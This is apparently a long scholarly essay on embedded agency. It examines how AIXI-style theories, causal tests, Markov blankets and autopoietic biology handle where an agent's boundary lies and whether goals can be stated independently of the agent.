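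This theorem also covers the copying environment, including the action sequences that defeat the original predictor, so even there the original predictor must eventually give the wrong bit almost no weight compared with the right one. The missing probability keeps it from being confident. On Martin and colleagues' interpretation, it correctly predicts what the next reward will be if there is one, but keeps assigning some probability to the agent's imminent death. Normalization removes that probability, which was AIXI's only way of representing its own end. A designer who wanted both confident predictions and a representation of death would have to add death back as an explicit state.

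Several questions remain open:

- Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to environments with randomness.
- Joint AIXI might never choose the action sequences that cause the failure, in which case the failure wouldn't matter in practice. Nobody has shown whether it does.
- The theorem has no bound on how long learning takes.
- Good predictions about what actually happens don't guarantee good predictions about actions the agent hasn't tried, and it needs those to choose well.

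The theorems also treat the goal as AIXI does. The agent receives the reward as part of its percept, and the formula that adds up the rewards is outside the world.

### Agents that predict themselves

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), researchers at MIRI, took a different approach in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*. They start from the fact that ordinary AIXI's environments can't contain other systems as powerful as AIXI. Trying to fix this by letting agents and environments be programs that can predict one another leads to a paradox, because a program could predict what it is about to do and then do the opposite.

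*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids the paradox with an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the same device. It answers some questions at random. If the contrary program queries the device about whether it is more likely than not to output 1, the device returns yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 half the time, and neither answer is wrong. An agent that can use this device can treat other agents as an ordinary part of its environment. According to MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* (2015), when such agents interact, they will play a Nash equilibrium, in which none of them could do better by changing strategy alone.

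Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the version of AIXI built on these oracles, partly because a computer can approximate at least one of them with guesses that eventually settle on the right answers. But many such oracles are possible, and the theory requires every agent to use the same one. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) concedes that this is hard to justify in the real world. The theory also gives agents unlimited computing power that nothing in their world has to supply. Their goal is the same as AIXI's, to maximize the sum of the rewards they receive as input.

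Self-AIXI keeps separate hypotheses about its environment and its own policy. It picks the action that looks best now, given how it expects to behave later. Wyeth says its inventors wanted to model how a learning system can turn slow planning into quick habits, and that Self-AIXI doesn't make much sense as a theory of embedded agency. The proofs also require the agent's actual policy to be among its hypotheses. The original paper gave no example where this holds, but reflective oracles provide one.

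Predicting one's own behavior has a drawback, which Wyeth illustrates with an agent that wants to get to another island. The agent is an excellent swimmer, and its best plan is to jump in and swim. But it has never jumped before, and once in the water it could also sink. If it doesn't trust itself to swim, it stays where it is and never finds out that it would have swum. AIXI would plan to jump and then swim because it trusts itself to follow through, but that trust also makes it keep going back into the radioactive room.

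Wyeth's own proposal combines joint prediction, planning one step ahead, and a reflective oracle. With the oracle, it makes surprisingly little difference whether the agent starts with separate beliefs about itself and its environment or with a single joint distribution, because either kind of agent can learn that the other view is right. The proposal isn't finished. Wyeth tried to prove that such an agent acts almost optimally if it trusts itself enough, but later marked the proof as broken and doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

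These agents get closer to modeling upkeep. The robot could learn that it behaves badly in certain rooms and stay out of them, but it would learn this only as a pattern in its behavior. The theory does not represent the robot's limited processor or battery, and Wyeth no longer expects AIXI-style theories to deal with computing limits directly.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent beliefs about whole "universes", each of which includes the agent and its learning process as well as everything around it. The agent predicts its own actions together with its percepts, so it can learn something about other agents from what it learns about itself. The paper constructs a new predictor, as an alternative to reflective oracles, to let such agents predict one another without contradiction.

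Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same AI. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that takes its copy's choice as fixed will defect, since defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the copy does. Two such agents get 1 each. An embedded agent expects its copy to make the same choice it does, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that their predictor gives more weight to universes in which agents resemble one another, because one short program can describe several similar agents.

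Unlike most research in this area, this work connects fairly directly to existing systems. A language model running as a coding agent also predicts its own commands and the server's responses as one stream of text.

The paper's results are about predicting other agents, although a universe includes everything and so could include the agent's power supply. The mathematics assumes endless histories of actions and percepts, with a reward between 0 and 1 in each percept, so the interaction never stops for lack of power. The agent is now part of the universe it predicts, but its goal is still defined by a reward signal from the rest of that universe.

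### Agents that their world computes

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) goes much further, in two stages. The first moves the agent's code and memory into the environment. At each time step the agent proposes its next program, and the environment returns the one it will run, which may be different. This change alone means that no agent can do as well as every other agent in every environment, because for any agent there is an environment that recognizes its code and always gives it a reward of 0, while every other agent gets 1.

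At this stage a separate, idealized computer still runs the agent's program. In the second step the environment does that too. Actions and observations drop out of the theory, and only a sequence of states π_1, π_2, … of the agent's part of the world remains. The value of the sequence so far is

V(π_1 … π_{t−1}) = Σ_{π_t} ρ(π_t | π_1 … π_{t−1}) × [γ_t u(π_1 … π_t) + V(π_1 … π_t)]

Here ρ gives the probability of the next state, u is a utility function, and γ_t is the weight on step t. Unlike AIXI's formula, which has a maximum at every step where the agent makes a choice, this one has none. The theory's only maximum comes at the start, when the designers pick the best initial program π_1 that fits within a given number of bits, and later states follow according to ρ.

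Orseau and Ring's example is a pattern in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Utility is 1 at each step while one part of the pattern, its "heart", is intact, and 0 afterward. Small moving patterns called gliders can drift in and destroy the heart. The best initial pattern is the one whose heart survives for the most steps on average, and it may need to detect and dodge gliders. The model fully includes the agent's upkeep, because the agent's computations take time and space on the grid and any damage to its cells impairs its ability to think.

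With this utility function, upkeep is also the goal, so the goal can't be stated without describing the agent. But Orseau and Ring mention another option, maximizing the number of live cells on the entire grid, which doesn't refer to the agent. An agent with that goal might still protect itself, but only to produce more live cells. So a goal can have independence of statement even in a model where the agent depends on its world for everything.

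The goal also doesn't have to be stored in the agent. Orseau and Ring point out that the utility function determines which initial program is best but need not appear in that program. The designers have the goal, and the agent may just be a pattern that happens to serve it well. Similarly, a trained model's weights might not represent the rule that scored it during training.

The theory faces two main objections. Wyeth and Hutter think it captures all the problems of embeddedness but assumes so little that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares raised a more technical problem, which MIRI's *New paper* (2014) summarizes. An agent that treats its future selves as ordinary parts of the environment has to reason about its own reasoning, and in one logical model, a naive way of doing this lets the agent put off an important task forever.

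The theory also leaves unclear what the agent is. Once the grid starts running, the heart may drift from its starting cells, and the original pattern may mix with its surroundings. Orseau and Ring say that π_t is then best seen as a window onto whatever part of the world the utility function evaluates. The designers could keep that window on the original square, move it with the heart, or widen it to cover the whole grid, and the rules of the grid don't determine which to choose.

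## Whether the agent's boundary is a fact or a choice

Some researchers think the person modeling a system chooses where any agent ends and its environment begins, as with Orseau and Ring's pattern in the Game of Life. The main objection, from biology, is that an organism makes and repairs its own boundary whether or not anyone is modeling it.

### Four conditions and a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, defend the first view in a very general form. They start from an account of agency by Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, which they rearrange into four conditions. (The original combines the last two.) A system has agency if:

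- it has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings
- it is the source of its own actions
- it has goals or norms that regulate its dealings with the environment
- it adjusts its behavior in light of those goals

Abel and colleagues argue that checking any of these conditions requires first making a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

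The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. If the person taps it along a dark corridor, they feel the floor through it, so it works like part of the arm. If they are measuring the stick, they treat it as an object. Whether the stick counts as part of the person, and so where the person's boundary lies, depends on the activity.

A bird that flaps its wings seems to be the source of its movement, while a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over does not. Drawing this distinction in general requires a causal model, and whether something counts as the source of its action can depend on which variables the model includes.

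We naturally say that a working thermostat aims to keep the room at a chosen temperature, but a broken one that always sets the room to 20° perfectly fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°". A reward function that is always zero is consistent with any behavior. An observer therefore needs some further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to tell meaningful goals from trivial ones. Whether a thermostat adapts similarly depends on what "adapts" means, since it responds to the temperature but always follows the same rule.

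The argument is informal, and Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mathematical definition of a frame. They also call the choices "arbitrary", which seems too strong. For boundaries and causal variables, they claim that several *plausible* choices exist, which already excludes some choices. They leave open how to choose among the rest, though they mention the option of preferring the frame that best predicts or explains what the system does.

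### How the best policy depends on the boundary

A program that learns to play video games usually shrinks each screen image before its neural network processes it. The agent sees small images if the shrinking is counted as part of the environment, and large ones if it is counted as part of the agent. The program runs identically either way, but *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that several standard quantities depend on where the boundary is drawn.

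Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations and only one available action, which gives a reward of 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. The learner can't tell the situations apart and estimates the action's value as 0.5. If whatever hides the difference belongs to the environment, the two situations count as one and the estimate is correct. If it belongs to the agent, the true values are 1 and 0, and the estimate is wrong in both situations. A standard kind of theorem then guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 under the first boundary but only −0.5 under the second, even though the learner has just one available action in both cases.

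The best policy can change too, as in this case, which adapts another of Jiang's examples to the coding agent. A bug has one of two causes, A or B, and each needs a different fix. The first line of a long log names the cause, but the harness trims that line before the model reads the log. With the current version of a library, the causes are equally likely. The agent can first switch to an older version, with which the cause is A 90% of the time.

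| The trimming belongs to | The agent observes | Best policy | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | The trimmed log | Switch to the older version and apply fix A | 90% |
| The agent | The full log | Apply whichever fix the log names, with either version | 100% |

The model can't carry out the second policy because it never receives the first line. Jiang uses this kind of case to show that an expert's demonstrations can be useless to a learner that sees less. A programmer who reads the whole log has no reason to switch versions, so an agent that copies the programmer won't learn the one step that would help it.

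The expected reward of any fixed policy doesn't depend on the boundary, since anyone can run the policy many times and take the average. Switching versions and applying fix A succeeds 90% of the time in both rows. The boundary only affects which other policies count as available, and so which one is best. Jiang also shows that some guarantees can be stated using only the functions a learner can represent, and these hold wherever the boundary is drawn.

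### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) proposes finding agents by experiment. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

In the main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and on the opposite side 25%. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. Going right finds the cheese with probability (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.7, and going left finds it with probability 0.3, so the mouse goes right. The experimenter then puts the cheese mostly on the left and gives the mouse time to learn. If the mouse starts going left, its behavior depends on the consequences, so it passes the test.

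A second experiment separates what the mouse wants from what it only uses. The experimenter makes the cheese equally likely to turn up wherever the mouse goes. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, its position mattered to it only as a way to get cheese.

A rock that happens to block a pipe fails the test, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A thermostat also fails, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues conclude something similar about most reinforcement learning policies. The finished policy fails because it is frozen, while the training process passes. A coding agent is harder to classify, because a user can tell it that a command now works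 differently, and it may well adapt without retraining.

The result of the test depends on which variables the experimenter includes in the model. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds it, and its readings are correct or not. In a model with all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the goal. Omitting the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, and omitting the readings makes it the goal. Kenton and colleagues find each of these reasonable in its context. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticizes the test because it can find an agent in one model and none in another that is essentially the same, depending on whether the model has separate variables for the rules that connect the others. The paper proposes a measure of the degree of goal-directedness that doesn't need those extra variables.

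The test can also miscount agents that share a goal. When a robot has exactly the same utility function as the person it helps, the algorithm merges the two into one agent. Kenton and colleagues treat this as a flaw to fix in later work.

However, the test can show that a description is wrong. In a common design for learning systems, a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an "actor" takes the action the critic rates highest. It is accurate to describe this system as two agents with different goals or, in less detail, as a single agent seeking reward. But a third description, which treats the critic as an agent and the actor as a mere mechanism, wrongly implies that the system has no incentive to influence the world or its reward, and the test rules it out. So more than one answer about where the agents are can be right, but other answers are wrong, and some of those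 would mislead a safety analysis.

### Markov blankets

Another approach looks for the boundary in statistics. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* defines it with a formula in which μ stands for the internal states, η for the external states and b for the blanket:

p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) × p(μ | b)

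Someone who knows the state of a Markov blanket learns nothing more about the outside by looking inside, or about the inside by looking outside. For a brain, the blanket consists of sensory receptors and muscles, and for a bacterium it includes the cell membrane. In a causal diagram, the blanket around a state consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects, according to *An Investigation of the Free Energy Principle for Emotion Recognition*.

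Researchers disagree about how much such a blanket explains. *Multiscale integration* treats it as a principled account of what belongs to a system. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020), in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, reply that blankets began as a tool for statistical inference, and that using them to draw conclusions about what exists requires further metaphysical premises. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, think this contrast is too sharp and prefer a continuum between the statistical and metaphysical readings.

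The philosopher Andy Clark has argued that Markov blankets are neither unique nor fixed. *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* supports the first point with simulations that produced blankets made of smaller blankets, much as an organ consists of cells, so one part of the world can lie inside several at once. Blankets also change over time, as when an animal's body grows or a person picks up a stick and puts it down again.

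In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch uses a version of the idea to define living systems. He divides the state of the world into an environment, a boundary and an interior, which he calls the "viscera". The boundary has an active part, which the interior mainly controls, and a passive part, which the environment mainly controls. For the coding agent, the commands it sends would be active and the text that comes back would be passive. Critch calls this boundary a "directed" blanket because influence goes out through the active part and comes in through the passive part.

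The separation only needs to hold approximately, and Critch measures the leaks. *Infiltration* is information that reaches the interior and the active part from the environment without passing through the boundary. *Exfiltration* is the corresponding leak outward. If the provider replaced the model's weights mid-task, for example, infiltration would rise, because the change would not have come through the text the agent reads. Critch's last condition is that the system's decisions keep all these conditions true. This allows a system to open its boundary on purpose. When two single-celled paramecia exchange DNA, neither violates the other's boundary as long as each keeps following its own decision rule.

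Measuring leaks lets us compare proposed boundaries, but a low score doesn't pick out a single one. Counting the whole world as the system removes every leak, because nothing remains outside. A boulder also leaks little and lasts a long time, so distinguishing it from an agent depends largely on what counts as making a decision, and Critch deliberately leaves the form of the decision rule open. In the comments on the post, Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, agrees with most of it but doubts that a boundary divides neatly into active and passive parts. Another commenter asks how the definition would apply to a baby, which starts inside its mother and acquires its boundaries over years.

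### Software and its interpreter

All these approaches are ways of deciding where to draw an agent's boundary, and they assume that the agent has some behavior of its own. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) rejects that assumption for software. Bennett argues that software is only a configuration of hardware, and that what it does depends on what interprets it. If f₁ is the program, f₂ the interpreter and f₃ the world, the outcome is f₃(f₂(f₁)), so a claim about how well f₁ performs alone is subjective. Bennett calls the usual view "computational dualism", after Descartes's division between mind and body.

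The main evidence concerns AIXI, which gives more weight to environments that short programs can produce. A program's length depends on the programming language or, more exactly, on the reference machine that runs it. The choice of machine matters little for pure prediction, because changing it changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it can matter greatly for an agent that acts.

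For any policy that a computer can carry out, such as always going left, it is possible to build a reference machine that favors one particular environment. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. In one version of the construction, AIXI gives this environment about 91% of the weight and its ordinary mixture of environments about 9%. On a scale where the best possible future is worth 1, going right is then worth at most 0.09. AIXI therefore keeps going left as long as it expects to get more than 0.1 that way. Since it never goes right, it never finds out that doing so would not have ended its rewards.

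This result doesn't establish Bennett's claim. The reference machine in AIXI's formula determines which environments AIXI considers likely before it has any evidence, and is not the computer that runs AIXI. Two versions of AIXI with different reference machines are therefore two agents with different beliefs, rather than one program that behaves differently on two computers. Leike and Hutter note that making AIXI explore more can reduce the problem. Meulemans and colleagues mention one method, Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its weight and acts for a while as if it were true. Bennett concedes that the f₁, f₂, f₃ notation is loose.

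Bennett is right on the simpler point that a program does nothing until something runs it, and the same model weights do behave differently in different harnesses. But a program's behavior depends on the rules of its language, which many machines can follow. Two computers that implement the language correctly will normally give the same results for the same program, so the user can move the coding agent's harness to a different server.

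Bennett's alternative treats the mind as part of the environment. It starts with a vocabulary, a set of facts that some part of the world, such as one particular computer, can express. Someone has to choose this vocabulary, just as someone has to choose a frame. A task is a set of inputs and correct outputs in the vocabulary, so stating a goal seems to require describing the thing that will pursue it. But Bennett also defines an "uninstantiated task", a function that supplies a version of one task for every vocabulary. So even a theory designed to remove the line between agent and environment allows someone to state a goal once for many machines. The user's sentence about the tests works similarly, since it has a meaning on any server.

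### Boundaries that systems make for themselves

The organizational reply is that a system that produces its own boundary settles where that boundary is. *Multiscale integration* gives the example of a cell, which assembles its membrane from loose molecules and must keep maintaining it or disperse into its surroundings. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) bases agency on this kind of self-maintenance, from the earliest cells to human beings. On this view, Abel and colleagues changed the first condition when they borrowed it. They have an observer pick out the individual, whereas in the original account a system makes itself an individual through its own activity.

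This is a good answer to the claim that boundaries are arbitrary. If a poison stops a cell from repairing its membrane, the cell falls apart, no matter how a biologist models it. A thermostat's casing is different, because a factory made it and the thermostat does nothing to maintain it.

The reply doesn't identify a single boundary, however. Each cell in a person's body produces its own membrane, and the body produces skin. All these boundaries are real, so a biologist still has to decide which one a question is about. A self-made boundary also isn't always the most useful one. Bohr's walker grew the skin and not the stick, but anyone predicting how the walker will get down a dark corridor should include the stick inside the boundary.

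Those who think an agent's boundary is a fact and those who think it is a choice largely agree in practice about present AI agents. A coding agent does not produce itself, since the provider trained its weights and the user installed its harness. If only self-production can make a boundary a fact, engineers have to choose where to draw this one.

### What this means for goals

Frame-dependence doesn't make all boundaries equally good. A train's speed depends on whether someone measures it from the platform or from another train, but either measurement can still be wrong. In the example of the trimmed log, someone who wants to know how well the present model can do should count the trimming as part of the environment, so that the comparison includes only policies the model can follow. Someone redesigning the harness may prefer to count the trimming as part of the agent, to see that passing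 on the full log could raise the success rate from 90% to 100%. Expecting the present system to succeed every time would be a mistake under any boundary.

The goal, that every test passes, is the same in both cases, so it can still be stated on its own. But someone who assumes the wrong boundary may judge the agent unfairly, for example by concluding that it ignored the first line of the log when it never received that line.

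Goals that mention the agent are less robust, like the earlier one of making the tests pass "without changing yourself":

| What counts as the agent | May it rewrite its harness? | May it add notes to its memory file? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Yes | Yes |
| The weights and the harness program | No | Yes |
| The weights, the harness program and the memory file | No | No |

Studying the server could not reveal which of these the user meant. The causal test and the leak measurements might show that some boundaries describe the system badly, but the user could have had good reasons for choosing any of the three.

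The user can avoid the problem by replacing "yourself" with a list, such as "do not change the weights, the harness files or the standing instructions". This version has independence of statement, and anyone can check it without a theory of agency. The user still had to choose a boundary to write the list, and the list can go out of date. If the agent later acquires a second memory file, the instruction doesn't protect the new file. A list of parts would work even less well for a cell, which keeps replacing its molecules.

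## Autopoiesis: goals that arise from self-maintenance

In the early 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that a cell is alive because it keeps producing its own parts. They called this self-production autopoiesis. They said that a system organized this way has no goals of its own, but later authors concluded that it does.

### What a cell produces

In *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, Maturana and Varela (1980) call living things machines, meaning that relations among their physical parts explain everything about them, with no special life force. An autopoietic machine is a network of processes that produce components. These components must keep regenerating the network that produced them and make it a distinct unit in space.

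A cell's components produce one another and maintain the conditions they need to do so. Its DNA specifies proteins, and many of those proteins are enzymes, which speed up the reactions that make more proteins, more DNA and the fatty molecules of the membrane. Smaller molecules control how fast the reactions run, and the membrane keeps everything close enough together to react. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) describes a further step that the DNA doesn't encode. A new protein is a chain that must fold into the right shape before it can work, and it folds properly only in the right chemical surroundings. The cell maintains those surroundings by moving nutrients, salts and waste across its membrane, which requires transport proteins that it made and folded earlier.

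A cell's production is closed in the sense that the parts that direct its chemistry are also products of that chemistry. But the cell is open to matter and energy, taking in sugar and releasing waste and heat. The closure depends on this exchange, because without it the cell would soon die.

Maturana and Varela compare a cell with a car and a crystal. A car contains many linked processes, but none of them makes the car's parts, which come from factories. A crystal is defined by the arrangement of its parts, which can last while nothing happens. The relations that define a cell are relations of production, so they vanish if production stops. An autopoietic machine, such as a cell, keeps its own organization constant the way a thermostat keeps a temperature constant.

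Machines that produce something other than themselves are called "allopoietic". The coding agent is allopoietic because it produces a program, while the provider produces the agent's weights and other people build its server. An agent that writes part of its own harness is still far from producing itself.

According to Maturana and Varela, none of this gives a cell a purpose. They call living things "purposeless systems" and think purposes belong to an observer's description of a machine and explain nothing about how it works. An essay by Maturana in the same book compares two groups of workers who each build a house. The first group has a book that describes the house they are aiming to build. In the second group, each of thirteen workers has an identical book of instructions that never describes a house. Both groups end up building a house, but in the second case only an observer knows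 that it is one. Maturana thinks genes work like the second group's books.

In Orseau and Ring's theory, an agent's program need not contain its goal either, but its designers still have that goal in mind. Maturana, by contrast, holds that an organism's goal exists only for someone observing it.

### From self-production to purpose

Varela later changed his mind. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) draw on autopoiesis and the work of the philosopher Hans Jonas to argue that organisms really do have purposes. On the usual reading of Immanuel Kant, people can only describe organisms *as if* they had purposes.

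Unlike a stone, an organism has to keep working to stay in existence, and it depends on materials that it may fail to find. Things outside it can therefore be good or bad for it. Weber and Varela conclude that every organism has a basic purpose, to maintain itself, and that a second purpose follows, to evaluate its surroundings by how they affect its self-maintenance.

One example is a bacterium swimming toward sucrose. Sucrose has the same chemical properties whether or not anything eats it, but it is food only because the bacterium can use it to maintain itself. If a mutation left the bacterium unable to digest sucrose, sucrose would no longer be food for it.

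The most doubtful step is from "this affects whether the bacterium continues" to "this matters to the bacterium". Rust affects whether a car continues, and few people think it matters to the car. Weber and Varela answer that a car doesn't produce itself, so there is no self for the rust to threaten. They also answer that we are living things and know purpose from our own experience, so we can recognize it in a bacterium that swims away from a harmful chemical. The first answer identifies a real difference between cars and bacteria. The second will persuade only people who already think that a bacterium resembles us in the relevant way.

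Ezequiel Di Paolo, whose account of agency Abel and colleagues borrowed, found another gap. As García-Valdecasas (2021) explains in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, autopoiesis gives a system only one norm, to continue, which the system either meets or doesn't. Suppose a cell dies when its energy store reaches zero. Two cells have 40 units each, but one is gaining 2 units a minute and the other is losing 2. Both are equally autopoietic, and the second will remain so for another 20 minutes, so the definition doesn't imply that it is already in trouble.

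In 2005, Di Paolo proposed adding adaptivity to autopoiesis. An adaptive system can tell whether it is moving toward or away from the limit of its survival, and can act on that difference before reaching the limit. An adaptive cell, for example, would start looking for sugar while it still had some energy left. With adaptivity, conditions can be better or worse for a cell that is still alive. A bacterium can use this difference to choose a direction, which it couldn't do if it could detect only that it was still alive.

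The idea that goals arise from self-maintenance only makes sense if the system can fail. Writers in this tradition call a system precarious if it will fall apart unless it keeps acting. Bich and Arnellos argue in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology* that instability was part of autopoiesis from the start, and Maturana and Varela's contrast between autopoietic systems and crystals supports them. Jonas holds, as do Weber and Varela, that an organism has something at stake because it is precarious. The pattern with a "heart" in Orseau and Ring's theory is also precarious, but its designers decided that the heart was worth preserving, whereas on Weber and Varela's view nobody has to decide this for a cell.

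### Assigned and intrinsic goals

Jaeger uses these ideas to argue that present AI systems aren't really agents. An organism's first goal is to stay alive, and "nobody told it to do so". This goal is intrinsic because it comes from the way the organism maintains itself. An algorithm's goals are always assigned by the person or organization it acts for, which also supplies its data and computing environment.

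Jaeger argues that a language model's goals still come from outside it, though people now assign them indirectly. Nobody writes the goals out line by line, but people choose what to train the model on and what to train it to do, such as completing text.

Jaeger also thinks organisms and computers have opposite designs. Engineers separate software from hardware so that one machine can run many programs. In a cell, DNA resembles software and enzymes resemble hardware, but the DNA specifies the enzymes, which in turn copy and read the DNA. Putting a program in a robot wouldn't remove this difference, because engineers would still supply the sensors, the motors and the rules that connect them to the program.

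Unlike an organism, a program also doesn't have to work to stay in existence. People can store it, erase it and reload it without affecting how well it runs. Anthropic's agents fit this description well, since a replacement harness can resume from a saved log. Jaeger draws the contrast a little too sharply, because laboratories can freeze bacteria for years and then revive them, although they can't restore a destroyed bacterium from a backup.

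Jaeger's distinction implies that the goals of present AI systems can be stated separately from their environment, because these systems don't maintain themselves. A user can ask an agent for code that passes its tests without mentioning the server the agent runs on, because the user pays for the server and the goal doesn't have to include its upkeep.

The second consequence is that the goals of a true agent, in Jaeger's sense, would not be separable. A cell's basic goal of maintaining itself lacks all three kinds of independence:

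- **Statement:** Nobody can apply "keep this cell going" without knowing what belongs to the cell.
- **Mechanism:** The cell makes the molecules that steer it toward food, so whatever encodes its goal is among the things it constantly rebuilds.
- **Upkeep:** If the cell could never fall apart, nothing would be good or bad for it, and on this view it would have no goals at all.

The coding agent differs on the last point. It would still have failing tests to fix even if it ran forever on a free, indestructible server.

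A goal can have the same wording for every agent and still depend on what counts as the agent, as "make the tests pass without changing yourself" does. The same applies to "stay alive", which a defender of separate goals might cite because it can be stated once for every organism.

Jaeger's first consequence needs a qualification, because dividing goals into assigned and intrinsic leaves out aims that arise in training without anyone choosing them. Suppose a model that wraps up its work early near its context limit really does aim to finish in time. No user assigned that aim, and it doesn't come from the model producing itself. Jaeger can say that the aim still comes from outside the model, through training, which may be true but doesn't help someone trying to describe the aim. Although designers can write a goal for a present-day system without describing the system, they may still have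 to study it to find out what goal it has.

### Does self-maintenance really produce goals?

Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, defend the original view that autopoietic theory contains no purposes. They criticize the enactive approach, which holds that organisms create a meaningful world through their own activity. Supporters of that approach point out that a bacterium's sensing and movement depend on each other, and they treat this mutual dependence as the source of its directedness toward things like food.

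Villalobos and Ward answer that a circle, unlike an arrow, has no start, end or direction. An observer can say that sensing causes movement or that movement causes sensing, and both descriptions fit the loop of sensing and movement equally well. The loop also runs through the surroundings, so nothing in it distinguishes one part as the environment toward which the rest is directed.

Supporters of the enactive approach also point out that a bacterium responds to some things around it and not to others. A candle flame does too, since it needs oxygen and doesn't react with argon, yet nobody thinks it seeks oxygen. Villalobos and Ward conclude that neither closure nor selective response is enough for purpose, and that anyone who thinks the two together are enough has to explain why.

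The argument about the circle works against the loop of sensing and moving, but Weber and Varela's case depends more on self-production and the risk of death. All points on a circle may be equivalent, but continuing and disintegrating are not equivalent for a cell. The flame is a harder case because it can also go out. Adaptivity better distinguishes it from a bacterium, because a flame that runs short of oxygen shrinks but does nothing to find more. Villalobos and Ward also allow that talk of purposes might be justified on other grounds, so their argument doesn't exclude this one.

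The philosopher Justin Garson objects that theories of this kind include things that plainly aren't alive. Garson is criticizing a later branch of the tradition, which explains a part's function by how it helps maintain the whole. In one example, gas leaks into a laboratory and knocks out every scientist who comes to seal the leak. The leak keeps itself going, but self-preservation isn't its function. Garson also mentions panic disorder, in which each attack makes a person more anxious and so more likely to have another.

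Matteo Mossio and Alvaro Moreno, who helped develop this branch, distinguish a cycle from closure. Balls on a frictionless billiard table could bounce off one another forever, but their motion wouldn't produce or repair the balls or the table. Similarly, the leak doesn't make the pipe or the gas. Panic disorder occurs in a system that maintains itself, but that system is the person, and the disorder can't sustain itself apart from the person. This reply deals with Garson's examples, but it requires a stricter idea than a process that keeps itself going.

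García-Valdecasas raises the more basic question of who benefits. On this view, an action has a purpose only if it is for the good of someone or something. In one example of what chemists call an autocatalytic group, molecules of type A speed up the production of B, B speeds up the production of C, and C speeds up the production of A. The group produces and regenerates itself, but García-Valdecasas can't find anything that benefits. The original molecules don't, since the reactions produce other molecules, and the "type" of molecule and the "set" are only abstractions.

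Maturana and Varela excluded autocatalytic groups because they depend on a container they don't make, such as a test tube. García-Valdecasas thinks this may be arbitrary, because if it doesn't matter what an autopoietic system is made of, it's unclear why it should matter whether it has a physical boundary. But Maturana and Varela's definition requires the network to make itself a distinct unit in space, so they can allow the boundary to be made of anything and still require the system to produce it.

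That reply excludes the three molecules but leaves open who benefits in a cell, which also keeps replacing its molecules. If the beneficiary is the organization that lasts through these replacements, it seems nearly as abstract as a "set". Jonas would accept that the organism is the form and not the matter, but would add that the form is real because it holds the matter together. García-Valdecasas prefers a theory called teleodynamics, in which several self-organizing processes restrain one another and so keep the whole from using up the conditions it depends on. Purposes still come from self-maintenance in this theory, so García-Valdecasas disagrees mainly about what kind of self-maintenance is enough.

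These cases suggest that self-production and adaptivity can occur separately:

| System | Makes its own parts and boundary? | Acts in time to avoid failing? |
|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | No | No |
| Autocatalytic molecules in a test tube | Parts only | No |
| Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot | No | Yes, if it has learned to go home and recharge |
| Coding agent | No | Sometimes, for example by saving notes before it runs out of context |
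| Bacterium | Yes | Yes |

The robot and the coding agent can behave as though they had something at stake. People in the autopoietic tradition would say that the stake belongs to their designers or users, which is plausible for a robot that recharges because somebody put a penalty in its reward function. But behavior alone doesn't distinguish the robot from the bacterium. The two differ in what produces them, and the argument that this difference matters depends on Weber and Varela's doubtful step.

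Another problem is that organisms sometimes act against their own survival. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. In a footnote, Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by its benefit to offspring, relatives or other members of the species. Jaeger treats human suicide as a tragic exception, in which a person has to overcome a strong instinct.

The first explanation is good biology, but it is a problem for the theory. If bees sting because stinging helped their relatives survive, the sting comes from the history of the species and not from the way this bee maintains itself. One could say that the colony is what maintains itself, and the enactivists Villalobos and Ward discuss do count ant colonies as autonomous. But then whether the bee is pursuing its own goal or the colony's depends on where we draw the boundary. Natural selection also begins to look a little like training, since it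 shapes what an organism tends to do and the organism has no control over it. No designer intends the results of selection, but they still don't come from the individual's self-maintenance.

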